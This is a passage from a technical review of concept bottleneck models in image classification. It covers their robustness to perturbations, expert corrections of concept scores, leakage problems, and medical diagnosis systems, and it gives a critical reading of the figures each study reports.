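Other researchers had reported that bottlenecks make models more robust. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the results conflict because some studies measured changes in the class and others measured changes in the concepts. For a fair comparison, they used an image generator with concepts built into it. They could change the generator's input slightly, which varies the whole image, or switch individual concepts on or off before generating the image. They then ran the images through an ordinary ResNet-50 and a bottleneck model built on the same network.

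On generated images of birds, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the ordinary one at every strength tested, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was statistically significant only when five of the 15 concepts were switched. Under deliberate attacks, the bottleneck model was more robust than the ordinary one when the attacker altered the generator's input and less robust when the attacker altered its concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck shifts a model's sensitivity from some kinds of change to others.

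Some of that sensitivity may be appropriate. A bird with five altered concepts looks like a different bird, and a model that detects concepts correctly might be right to predict another species. The study also used only generated images on which the two models had agreed beforehand, so its figures may not apply to photographs.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the image from attacks on the concept scores, and considers models even more susceptible to attacks on the scores. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studied attacks on concept scores for 15 bird species. With a linear classifier, the smallest change to the scores that changes the prediction from species $y$ to species $t$ is the gap between their logits divided by $\lVert w_t-w_y\rVert$, the distance between their weight vectors.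 Sridhar reports that a new training penalty raised the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and lowered accuracy by about 2%.

The second number can't be a real distance. The model has 312 concept scores, each between 0 and 1, so no two lists of scores are more than $\sqrt{312}\approx 17.7$ apart. If one bird's scores were further than that from the nearest boundary between species, every possible list would lie on the same side of that boundary, and the model would give the same species for every photograph. Experts would also be unable to change the predicted species by correcting the scores.

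### The Stable Vision Concept Transformer

*Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a vision transformer designed to keep its concepts stable. The language model GPT-3, rather than human annotators, supplied the concepts by listing features for each diagnosis. Filters removed entries that were too long, too close to the name of a diagnosis or too similar to one another. CLIP then scored the training images against the remaining phrases. The lists ranged from 21 concepts for lung scans to 82 for blood cells.

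The model takes the vision transformer's feature vector $h$ and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W_c$ to get the concept scores. It then joins the two, and a linear layer predicts the diagnosis from both:

$$\hat y=W_1h+W_2(W_ch)=(W_1+W_2W_c)\,h.$$

The second form makes it questionable to call this an explanation. The concept scores are only a linear function of the image features, so they add no information, and a linear layer that received $h$ alone could compute exactly the same diagnosis. The classifier can also bypass the concepts by using the image features directly. Hu and colleagues say that joining the features mitigates leakage, but it violates the fourth premise, that the class depends on the image only through the concepts.

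Stability comes from a separate step called denoised diffusion smoothing. The method adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model, and computes the concepts and diagnosis from the cleaned image. It repeats this several times. The added noise tends to hide small changes to the original image, and the diffusion model then restores most of the picture.

The theory gives two guarantees for every input within a distance $R$ of the original. At least a chosen fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring concepts remain in the top $k$, and the class probabilities change by no more than a limit $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is small enough compared with the lead of the most likely class, the diagnosis stays the same. Both guarantees require enough noise. For the class probabilities, the condition on the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ is

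$$\sigma^2\ge\frac{\alpha R^2}{2\gamma},$$

where $\alpha>1$ is a parameter of the measure used to compare probabilities. Doubling the protected distance takes twice as much noise.

The protected distance is tiny at the noise level used in the experiments. Suppose the model gives one diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and the next 0.05. Even with the best $\alpha$, the formulas protect the diagnosis only up to about $1.25\sigma$. With $\sigma=8/255$, that is about 0.04, measured as the length of the whole change across all 150,528 pixel values. The strongest changes in the experiments had a limit of 10/255. If that limit applied to each pixel value, as is usual for this kind of attack, the whole change could have a length of 15, roughly 400 times the protected distance. The guarantee therefore adds little support to the results below, which rest on experimental evidence.

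The table compares the stable model with a label-free bottleneck, which gets its concepts the same way but predicts from them alone. "Concept change" is the length of the change in the concept vector divided by the vector's original length, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unchanged images: bottleneck / stable model | Accuracy, changed images: bottleneck / stable model | Concept change: bottleneck / stable model |
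|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 93.6% / 99.1% | 88.7% / 97.2% | 0.40 / 0.17 |
| Covid19-CT (lung scans) | 79.8% / 81.4% | 65.1% / 71.7% | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 95.0% / 97.0% | 75.6% / 92.7% | 0.69 / 0.51 |
| OCT2017 (retinal scans) | 97.5% / 99.5% | 90.6% / 98.5% | 0.41 / 0.36 |

The stable model kept more of its accuracy on all four datasets. Its concepts were clearly steadier for skin lesions and blood cells, slightly steadier for retinal scans and barely steadier for lung scans, where the change was still 71% of the vector's length. The result for skin lesions also depended on the list of concepts: when Hu and colleagues generated two new lists, the concept change rose from 0.17 to 0.33 with one and 0.26 with the other. They don't report the share of top concepts that stayed the same, which is what the theory is about.

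It is also unclear how the researchers altered the images. According to the description of the experiments, they used PGD, a standard adversarial attack, but according to the discussion of limitations, they tested only Gaussian noise. If the second account is right, the results show that the explanations withstand Gaussian noise, but not whether they withstand adversarial attacks.

The gains in stability come from the smoothing step, not from the way the model combines its features. Without smoothing, the combined model's concepts changed more than the bottleneck's on three of the four datasets. Hu and colleagues note that adding smoothing to the bottleneck makes its explanations about as stable as those of their full model. They call stable explanations faithful, but a list of concepts can stay the same under noise even when the diagnosis comes from the image features used alongside it.

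### Concept-guided fine-tuning

The third kind of robustness has the largest measured gains. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) observe that vision transformers often rely on backgrounds, which makes them less reliable when an object appears somewhere unusual. They fine-tune a trained model so that its decisions depend on the regions that show relevant concepts.

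The method chooses and locates concepts automatically. The language model GPT-4o-mini proposes concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and GroundedSAM, a tool that outlines objects described in a text prompt, locates them in the images. The method drops concepts that GroundedSAM finds in fewer than 15% of a class's images, which left 1,852 concepts for 500 ImageNet classes, or fewer than four per class on average. For each training image, the method merges the outlines of all the concepts into a single mask.

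A relevance map shows what the model currently relies on. The method computes it with AttnLRP, which starts from the class score and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the tokens that contributed to it. This gives each patch a relevance $\Phi_p$ between 0 and 1.

The training loss has two parts, one for alignment and one for classification:

$$L=0.8\,L_{\mathrm{align}}+0.2\,L_{\mathrm{cls}},$$

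$$L_{\mathrm{align}}=-0.5\,\big\langle\log\Phi_p\big\rangle_{\mathrm{in}}-1.2\,\big\langle\log(1-\Phi_p)\big\rangle_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

The angle brackets denote averages over the patches inside and outside the mask. The alignment part raises relevance on the concepts and lowers it everywhere else, with more than twice as much weight on the lowering. The classification part raises the model's confidence in the class it already predicts, whether or not that class is correct. Without the classification part, the maps come to resemble the masks but accuracy falls.

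Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three for each of the 500 classes. Elisha and colleagues then tested four networks, three vision transformers and one convolutional network, on classes they had used for fine-tuning and on classes they had not. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Test images | Classes seen in fine-tuning | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | +0.4 | +0.4 |
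| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool standard models) | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and viewpoints) | +6.1 | +6.5 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and sculptures) | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | +2.4 | +0.8 |

The gain on unseen classes is the most interesting result, because it can't have come from training on those classes' concepts. The model seems to have learned more generally to ignore backgrounds. That would also explain why accuracy improved less on drawings and sketches, which often have little background. But on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A, ViT-Base's accuracy on unseen classes only rose from 17.2% to 25.4%, so it still gets about three quarters of these images wrong.

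Much of this improvement is possible without concepts. Elisha and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with masks of the whole object. On ImageNet-A, ViT-Base scored 16.09% originally, 24.12% with object masks and 26.05% with concept masks, so object masks alone gave about four fifths of the gain. On ObjectNet they gave more than nine tenths. Even the remaining difference is uncertain, because the paper's overall scores for the concept-trained ViT-Base on ImageNet-A range from 24.11%, about the same as with object masks, to 27.92%. Concept masks have a clearer advantage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where they raised accuracy from 81.5% to 82.6% and object masks lowered it to 80.3%.

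Removing parts of the loss supports the same conclusion. Accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.11% to 19.14% without the term that lowers relevance outside the mask, but only to 24.10% without the term that raises relevance on the concepts. Nearly all of the benefit on that dataset therefore came from lowering relevance outside the mask.

The method also has some results for moved and resized objects, which ASCENT-ViT lacks. On a synthetic benchmark that varies one property at a time, it raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 40.3% to 52.2% for rotated objects and from 55.3% to 63.2% for objects of different sizes. An earlier method that uses whole-object masks reached 51.7% and 62.5%. These are all classification accuracies, and nobody measured whether the relevance maps turned with the objects.

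Elisha and colleagues found that the maps matched objects better after fine-tuning. For ViT-Base, the overlap with human outlines rose from 62.9% to 68.2%. But they measured this on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and for the harder collections they show only selected examples, such as a newt that the original model mistook for a scorpion.

The method merges all the concepts into one mask, so the fine-tuned model has no score or map for any individual concept. Its relevance map may cover a bird's beak and wings, but it can't show that the model recognised a beak, let alone a curved one. A birder who disagreed with the model would have no concept score to change.

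## What happens when an expert corrects a concept

In a concept bottleneck model, a birder who finds the score for "curved beak" too high can lower it, and the model then predicts the species again from the corrected scores. Researchers call this an intervention. According to the argument for alignment, the correction should improve the prediction, and for the reason the birder had in mind.

In nearly all experiments on this question, a program stands in for the expert. It looks up the annotation for a test image and enters that value in place of the model's score. The results therefore show how much a model gains from values that match the annotation, which may differ from the values a person would enter after looking at the photograph.

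### Correcting a bottleneck model step by step

First, $f$ computes all the concept scores from the image. The expert chooses a concept, checks it in the image and replaces its score, leaving the other scores unchanged. Then $g$ computes the class from the edited scores, without using the image again.

Suppose $g$ classifies a bird as species A or B, and the logit for A minus the logit for B is $4s-2$, where $s$ is the score for "curved beak". With a score of 0.9, the difference is 1.6 and the probability of A is 0.83. If the birder sees a straight beak and changes the score to 0, the difference becomes −2 and the probability of A falls to 0.12.

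Koh and colleagues first tested this procedure systematically in 2020. On the knee x-rays, they replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones, in a fixed order they had chosen using separate images. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error in the severity grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, so one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but Koh and colleagues note that only a study with real users could establish this. They also point out that correcting a concept can help even if the concept doesn't cause the disease. Swelling, for example, may be good evidence of arthritis without causing it.

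Corrections were more complicated for the bird images, because $g$ received logits, which have no fixed maximum, so there was no obvious number for "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits in the training images for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They also corrected related concepts together, so a simulated birder who reported a red wing also set "black wing" and the other wing colours to absent. If a part was hidden, they left its scores unchanged. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after corrections to several groups, probably because the groups were corrected in random order and many of the questions were irrelevant to the bird in the picture.

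Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic because the simulated birder never makes a mistake and takes every value from the class-level labels. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) corrected every concept in the same way in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, and the bird classification error fell to zero. But each species has a unique list of class-level labels, so entering the whole list in effect names the species.

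Some later tests reveal even more about the correct answer. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that writes a caption for each image and then classifies the caption. To simulate a correction, the researchers added the top-ranked concept of the true class to the caption, which only someone who already knew the flower could have done. On the 20 flower classes that the model most often got wrong, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%.

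### Which concept to correct first

An expert's time is expensive, so the order of corrections matters. Shin and colleagues compared several ways to choose the next concept for a bird:

| Rule | Concept to correct next |
|---|---|
| Random | Any concept |
| Uncertainty | The one whose score is closest to 0.5 |
| Contribution | The one with the most influence on the current prediction |
| Expected change | The one whose correction should change the class probabilities most |
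| Largest error | The one whose score is furthest from the truth |

To halve the error, an expert had to correct 43 concepts in random order but only 12 in order of uncertainty. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by less than 4 percentage points in random order and by more than 16 in order of uncertainty. The gap was smaller when the expert corrected whole groups of concepts, where halving the error took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty.

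The expected-change rule sets each concept to 0 and to 1, and weights the resulting changes by the model's current score for that concept. If the score for "curved beak" is 0.9, the change from setting it to 1 counts nine times as much as the change from setting it to 0. For $k$ concepts, $g$ has to run $2k+2$ times, or 226 times for the 112 bird concepts. These runs take little time compared with the expert's work unless the model is very large.

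Correcting the largest errors first worked very well, but nobody can apply this rule in practice because it requires knowing the true values. Its success also shows a weakness of the uncertainty rule, which leaves confident mistakes until last. A birder using the uncertainty rule would only reach the confident errors that Ramachandram's model made on a Tennessee warbler near the end.

Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images also helped, with difficult bird images receiving more than easy ones.

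Missing concepts limited how much corrections helped in Shin and colleagues' artificial data. When half of the relevant concepts were hidden, the error was still about 13% after they had corrected all the others.

### How training affects the benefit

The effect of corrections on a concept bottleneck model depends on which of the three ways it was trained. Koh and colleagues found that on knee x-rays, the independent version, in which $g$ learns from the true annotations, performed slightly worse than the others before any corrections and better once all ten concepts had their true values. In the sequential and joint versions, $g$ learns from the scores that $f$ produces, so its training rarely included inputs like the corrected values. Shin and colleagues also found that independent training generally made corrections most effective.

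Joint training can make corrections useless. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss very little weight on the knee x-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The form of $g$ also matters. On the same task, a linear $g$ gained less from corrections than a small neural network did, though the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference. The smaller gain is a concern for models such as the Concept Transformer, whose final step is linear.

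Another approach is to include corrections in the training. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, did this with concept embedding models (CEMs). In a CEM, correcting a concept to "present" replaces its mixed vector with the pure "present" vector. Their version, IntCEM, starts each training step with the true values of about a quarter of the concepts. It then corrects up to six more and predicts the class before and after those extra corrections. The class loss is

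$$L_{\mathrm{pred}}=\frac{L_{\mathrm{before}}+\gamma^{T}L_{\mathrm{after}}}{1+\gamma^{T}},$$

where $T$ is the number of extra corrections and $\gamma$ is 1.1. After six of them, a mistake counts 1.77 times as much as a mistake before them. IntCEM also learns which concept to ask about next, by imitating a rule that always picks the correction most helpful to the true class. That rule needs the class label, which is available during training but not in use.

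IntCEM named 78.0% of the birds correctly without corrections, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary CEM, but it became more accurate than every other model in the comparison once concepts were corrected. On the birds and on a set of celebrity faces, correcting about a quarter of the concepts, chosen at random, raised its accuracy by roughly 10%. After many random corrections, it was more accurate than an ordinary CEM corrected in the most helpful order.

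Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found two side effects of the training. They detected more leakage in IntCEM than in CBMs or ordinary CEMs, and they suggest that the model uses the leaked information to benefit from corrections. The model also responds more strongly to any correction, including a malicious one.

### Why attention scores are harder to correct

In an ordinary concept bottleneck, an expert can change one score without changing the others. The relevance scores of a Concept Transformer are shares of attention that add up to one, so an expert who lowers one score must also decide how to divide the difference among the others.

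In the example with two patches and three concepts, the relevance scores were 0.4 for "red wing", 0.4 for "curved beak" and 0.2 for "black eye", and species A had a probability of 0.60. If a birder rules out the red wing and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probability of A falls to 0.40. But the model's scores always sum to one, and these add up to 0.6. Dividing the remaining scores by 0.6 restores the sum to one and gives 0.67 for "curved beak" and 0.33 for "black eye". The logits become 0.33 for A and 1.0 for B, and the probability of A falls further, to 0.34.

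In this example, rescaling multiplies both logits by the same factor, so the model predicts B either way and only its confidence changes. In a model with separate modules for spatial and global concepts, rescaling the scores in one module gives it more weight relative to the other, which can change the predicted species. The guarantee of Proposition 1 also no longer applies with rescaling, because it covers setting a score to zero while all the others stay fixed.

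Adding a concept is harder than removing one. A score of 1 for "curved beak" would mean that every patch attends only to the beak concept and that the bird has no other relevant property. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a compromise for another model that normalises its concept scores. The method adds an offset, based on the 90th percentile of the positive scores, to the score of each concept that is present. It then normalises all the scores again, so confirming one concept lowers the scores of those the expert has not mentioned.

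Averaging over attention heads also makes an expert's correction ambiguous. ASCENT-ViT has two heads for spatial concepts and two for global ones. If an expert corrects the average of two heads, there are many ways to divide the new value between them, and different divisions can favour different species.

### What it would mean to correct a map

A birder may also disagree with where the model locates a concept. Suppose the map for "curved beak" marks a twig, and the birder moves the same amount of attention to the beak. In a Concept Transformer, the prediction stays the same, because it doesn't depend on where a concept's attention falls.

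To affect the prediction, the birder has to correct which concepts a patch shows. In the example, patch 2 gives 0.1 of its attention to "red wing", 0.6 to "curved beak" and 0.3 to "black eye". If the birder says that it shows only a black eye, its weights become 0, 0 and 1. The relevance scores are then 0.35, 0.1 and 0.55, which still add up to one and so need no rescaling, and the probability of species A rises from 0.60 to 0.65. This kind of correction takes a lot of work in a real image, because one patch can change a relevance score by at most 1/196. Correcting a wing would mean painting a mask over it.

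Removing a concept from the map patch by patch can also shift a patch's attention to a concept it doesn't show. Suppose one patch gives a weight of 0.8 to "red wing" and 0.2 to "curved beak", and the birder deletes "red wing". Rescaling the patch's weights to add up to one then puts all its attention on "curved beak", even though the patch may show only a wing. Models that score each concept independently, such as EA-CBM, don't have this problem.

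### ASCENT-ViT's test

Sinha and colleagues tested corrections in ASCENT-ViT, the Concept Transformer's attention module alone and an ordinary CBM, using images of birds, handwritten digits and the Animals with Attributes 2 dataset. They measured the percentage of each model's misclassified images that became correct after a correction. They report that ASCENT-ViT did best and, to their surprise, that the attention module alone did worse than the CBM.

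The paper reports these results only as curves, without exact numbers or the spread between runs. It doesn't explain what value a corrected concept received or whether the other scores were rescaled. The measure also doesn't count correct predictions that a correction would make wrong. Each model has its own set of mistakes, so the percentages refer to different images.

More importantly, they could correct only global concepts, which have no map. The test didn't include corrections like the birder's, because a curved beak has a location in the image. It therefore doesn't show that better maps lead to better corrections.

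It is also unclear why the feature pyramid would help here, since it may not affect the scores of global concepts. The advantage could instead come from the spatial concepts, which still contribute to the class after the correction.

### When the score means something else

Saralajew and colleagues object to the whole procedure. If "curved beak" scores actually track the species, $g$ learns to use them as evidence about the species. A birder who changes a score after looking at the beak then gives $g$ a number that describes the beak instead.

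Suppose a "curved beak" score actually depends on plumage, and is high in 99% of photographs of species A and 1% of those of species B. A low score is then evidence of 99 to 1 against A. Suppose also that the beak itself looks curved in 90% of photographs of A and 30% of those of B, because the viewing angle varies. A beak that looks straight is then evidence of only 7 to 1 against A (70% to 10%). If the other concepts favour A by 20 to 1, the probability of A should be 0.74 after the birder reports a straight beak. But $g$ treats the corrected score as evidence of 99 to 1, so the probability falls to 0.17 and the model gives the wrong species, even though the birder was right about the beak.

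Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, but Shin and colleagues had described a real case in which an accurate one can backfire. Most black terns in the bird dataset have black underparts, but a minority have white ones. Class-level labels mark every black tern as having black underparts. A birder who correctly enters "white" for one of the minority can therefore cause a mistake, and a correction helps only if it changes the value to "black", which is false for that bird.

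Hidden parts cause a similar problem. Shin and colleagues took bird images for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, then followed the common practice of entering "absent" for any concept the annotator could not see. The error rose to more than seven times its original level, because $g$ had learned to classify birds with concepts such as a black wing marked as present even when the wing was out of view.

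One remedy is region supervision, as in EA-CBM, which trains each concept's score to depend on the part of the image the concept refers to. This should make the score match what a birder sees more closely. But a score can depend on the right region and still track the species, and $g$ may hardly use the score. In Ramachandram's jointly trained model, attention was well placed, but corrupting half the concepts barely affected accuracy, so correcting them would probably have little effect too.

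Independent training and IntCEM address the mismatch directly by training $g$ on true or corrected concept values. $g$ then learns what the annotation means, regardless of which image features $f$ uses. But the black tern problem remains if the annotation describes the species instead of the photograph, as class-level labels do, so this remedy needs image-level labels.

The third remedy changes what a correction does, because a CEM computes both vectors for a concept from the image. Switching from "present" to "absent" therefore leaves other evidence in place. In the example above, some of the plumage evidence for species A could survive in the "absent" vector and prevent the error. However, nobody can tell how much of the new prediction comes from the birder's judgement. Calibrating the scores also helps. If the concept is present in about 80% of images with a score of 0.8, an expert who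 replaces 0.8 with 1 at least makes a change of known size.

### Corrections on shifted images

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that CEMs and similar models often fail to benefit from corrections when an image differs from the training data. Corrections should be most useful on these images, because the model makes many mistakes on them and an expert may not. For example, a radiologist may still recognise a bone spur in a noisy x-ray that confuses the network.

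On CIFAR-10, with automatically generated concept labels, correcting every concept raised a CEM's accuracy from 80.1% to 90.6% on clean images and from 32.9% to 75.3% on images with random black and white specks. A 15-point gap remained even though the corrected concepts were the same for both sets. An ordinary CBM reached 89.3% on both sets after full correction.

The difference comes from what a correction supplies. In an ordinary CBM, it replaces the score with a fixed number, so once every score is corrected, no information from the noisy image remains. In a CEM, it selects a vector that the network computed from the noisy image, and this vector is unlike those $g$ was trained on. The researchers call this leakage poisoning, because the extra information that helps on ordinary images does harm on unfamiliar ones. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) also warns of this weakness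 in models that let image information bypass the concepts.

As a minimum standard, the 2025 paper proposes that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. To meet it, the researchers built MixCEM. For each concept, the "present" vector is

$$v^{+}=\bar v^{+}+\big(1-H(\hat c)\big)\,r^{+}(x),$$

and the "absent" vector has the same form. Here $\bar v^{+}$ is the same for every image, $r^{+}(x)$ carries the extra information from image $x$, and $H(\hat c)$ is the uncertainty of the concept score in bits. At a score of 0.5, the uncertainty is 1 and the image-specific part disappears. At 0.9, it is 0.47, so 53% of that part remains. Training also includes a class loss that uses only the fixed vectors and the true concepts, which teaches $g$ to manage without the rest. After training, the researchers calibrate the concept scores.

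In a test on Animals with Attributes 2 with only a tenth of the concepts, correcting all of them raised MixCEM's accuracy from 88.7% to 98.0% on clean images and from 16.7% to 83.7% on noisy ones. Its lead over a CEM on the noisy images reached about 48 percentage points. MixCEM met the minimum standard on most datasets, but not on CIFAR-10 and not always on the celebrity faces, where the concept labels are unreliable.

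The method depends on concept scores becoming less certain when an image is unfamiliar. This did happen with noisy images, but a model that gives confident, wrong scores for a new kind of image would keep most of the harmful information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that an expert can't correct a concept if the noise is so strong that they can't recognise it either.

Misleading backgrounds are a different kind of shift. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for a jointly trained CBM. In a version of this test with an incomplete concept list, MixCEM was more than 10 points more accurate than IntCEM after all the corrections.

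### Experts who are unsure or wrong

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied what happens when the person making the correction is unsure. The original bird annotations record certainty only in words such as "probably", so a researcher has to decide what number to enter. Collins and colleagues found that this choice could greatly change accuracy. Someone unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may also be certain that it isn't rounded, and corrections were much less useful when the researchers spread the doubt over every shape.

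They therefore collected a new set of annotations, CUB-S. Each of 89 crowdworkers described two birds by giving probabilities for the plausible options in all 28 concept groups, for a total of 4,984 annotations. About half the images were ones the models usually got wrong. Most workers were reasonably well calibrated, though the many easy zeros, such as for "purple", make their calibration look better than it was. On average, they gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much.

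Entering these judgements into CEMs helped less than entering the official labels. Some corrections turned a wrong answer into a right one, and others did the opposite. Training on uncertain labels made up part of the difference, but in simulations, too much uncertainty in training also made results worse. The workers were not ornithologists. The comparison also treats the species' usual properties as the truth, so some of the workers' "errors" may be accurate descriptions of unusual birds.

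Outright mistakes in the corrections reduce accuracy more. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that even a few wrong corrections lower accuracy markedly. Mistakes in the training labels are also hard to undo later. A model trained with 40% of its labels corrupted was still less accurate after all its concepts had been corrected than a model trained on clean labels and given no corrections.

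A model unaffected by wrong corrections would be no better, because it would presumably be unaffected by right ones too. *REC-CBM* (2026) compares the effects of correct, random and deliberately wrong corrections on a model that grades students' written answers. If the grade depends on the concepts, accuracy should rise with correct corrections and fall with random or wrong ones, as it did there. The model allows for errors in its own concept predictions, which makes it more reliable without corrections but slightly reduces how much corrections can improve it.

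The usual procedure overwrites the model's score with the expert's answer, as though the expert were always right. Suppose a calibrated model gives "curved beak" a probability of 0.9, and a birder who is right 80% of the time says the beak is straight. If their errors are independent, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of a curved beak, a probability of 0.69. Overwriting would set it to 0. Combining the two judgements requires knowing how reliable each expert is, and the workers who annotated CUB-S differed widely in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy.

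## What has been shown in medical diagnosis

Doctors already describe images in terms of named features. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma examines the lesion through a dermoscope, an illuminated magnifier that removes reflections from the skin, and looks for a short list of signs. A radiologist describes the shape and margin of a breast mass in standard terms. Medical concept models can therefore use an existing vocabulary, and their users are qualified to question it. But some medical labels restate the diagnosis instead of giving a reason for it, and two doctors often record different features for the same image.

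### Medical concepts and the people who annotate them

Dermoscopy checklists contain concepts such as "pigment network", "streaks" and "blue-whitish veil". Some have more than two possible values. A pigment network, for example, can be typical, atypical or absent. Ordinary photographs of the skin don't show such fine structures, so dermatologists describe these photographs in coarser terms, such as "plaque", "nodule" and "crust". SkinCon, a collection of such photographs, has 48 concepts. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) kept only 18 of them, because the others lacked annotations for more than 99% of the images.

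Breast radiologists use a reporting standard called BI-RADS, which links image features to cancer risk. A circumscribed (sharply defined) margin suggests a benign mass, while a spiculated margin, with spikes radiating into the tissue, suggests cancer. BI-RADS also has an overall category for how suspicious the findings are. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, note that this category may include a radiologist's intuition about the whole image. A model that used the category as a concept would justify its diagnosis with a radiologist's opinion on the same question.

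Segmented structures can have this problem in an extreme form. In Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, pathologists outlined the tumours, and a small patch of a slide is labelled "tumour" if its centre contains any outlined tissue. A concept called "tumour" would predict that label perfectly without explaining it. Crowded or irregular cell nuclei would be a reason for the label, because a pathologist can check them before deciding on the diagnosis. The "tumour" and "cyst" concepts that ASCENT-ViT uses on kidney scans have the same weakness, since a map can show where the model found a tumour but not why it identified the tissue as one.

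Datasets of annotated medical concepts are small because expert annotators are expensive. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 dermoscopic images, compared with 1,023 lesions in an earlier system of this kind. They used a list of ten signs of melanoma, such as "grey patterns", and eight signs of a nevus (a harmless mole). One of the eight is "melanoma simulator", a nevus that looks like a melanoma, so this label presupposes the diagnosis.

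Chanda and colleagues also measured how far clinicians agree on these signs. In the first part of their study, clinicians diagnosed images without help and selected the signs that supported their diagnosis. The overlap between two clinicians' selections $A$ and $B$ is the Dice coefficient,

$$\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

which is 0 if they share no signs and 1 if the selections are identical. If each selects two signs and they share one, it is 0.5. Over 5,165 pairs of clinicians, the average was only 0.28, and the median was close to zero.

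Some of this disagreement is about the diagnosis, because clinicians who see a melanoma and those who see a nevus select from different halves of the list. Comparing the clinicians with the researchers' model separates disagreement about the diagnosis from disagreement about the reasons for it. The overlap between clinicians and model was 0.46 when both diagnosed melanoma and 0.23 when both diagnosed a nevus. The overall average was 0.27, so the overlap must have been below 0.1 when their diagnoses differed. Even people who agree on the diagnosis therefore often give different reasons for it. The model agrees with clinicians only about as well as they agree with each other, although the paper describes it as strongly aligned with them.

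Harmanani and colleagues had a single radiologist label 15 concepts in BUS-BRA, a set of 1,875 breast ultrasound images. If only one person labels each image, the model learns that person's habits along with the diagnostic signs, and nobody can measure how much annotators would disagree. This weakens the first premise of the case for alignment, that the annotation records what the image shows.

### How recent systems get from concepts to a diagnosis

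Wu and colleagues' model, UniCon, is designed for datasets that use different concepts. It starts from BiomedCLIP, the medical relative of CLIP. For each value of each concept, such as "atypical pigment network", a vision-language model writes a definition, a synonym, a borderline case and a counterexample. BiomedCLIP's text encoder turns these into vectors $t$. The model also learns a query for each concept, which gathers evidence from the patch tokens of several layers into a vector $q$. The score for one value is

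$$s=\sum_{x}\alpha_x\cos(q,t_x)-\beta\,\alpha_{\mathrm{neg}}\cos(q,t_{\mathrm{neg}}),$$

where the sum covers the first three descriptions, the last term subtracts similarity to the counterexample, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned weights.

A "reliability gate" first multiplies each concept's scores by a number between 0 and 1, which should be low for concepts that don't apply, such as a pigment network in an ordinary photograph. A classifier then predicts the disease from the gated scores, much as in a standard concept bottleneck. The gate could be a source of leakage, because the model computes it from the image and the final stage of training adjusts it to improve the diagnosis.

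*A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scores with maps. Existing programs, or tools, produce these maps by marking structures such as cell nuclei, the outline of a skin lesion or its pigment network. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, selects three of the 12 tools for each image, and a convolutional network predicts the diagnosis from their maps alone. The network can therefore use the location of structures as evidence, which the Concept Transformer does not.

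The tools need no new concept labels, though people annotated the data used to build some of them. Some tools' outputs are closer to the diagnosis than others. One marks the contours of nuclei, while another labels each nucleus as cancerous or not, which is nearly the diagnosis itself on a lymph node slide. MedGemma's choice of tools made little difference to accuracy on Camelyon17, which was 92.3% with its selection, 92.1% with all the tools for such slides and 91.7% with three random tools. Its selection of a tool is therefore poor evidence that the diagnosis needed that tool.

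MedCBR, Harmanani and colleagues' system, makes its diagnosis without using its concept predictions. A vision-language model first writes a report for each training image, using the true concepts, the diagnosis and the BI-RADS guideline. The researchers then train a CLIP vision transformer to match images with these reports, while one output predicts the concepts and another predicts cancer. Finally, a language model receives both predictions and the guideline and writes an explanation, with instructions to assume that the diagnosis is correct. The explanation therefore justifies a diagnosis already made, and changing a concept would change the text but not the diagnosis.

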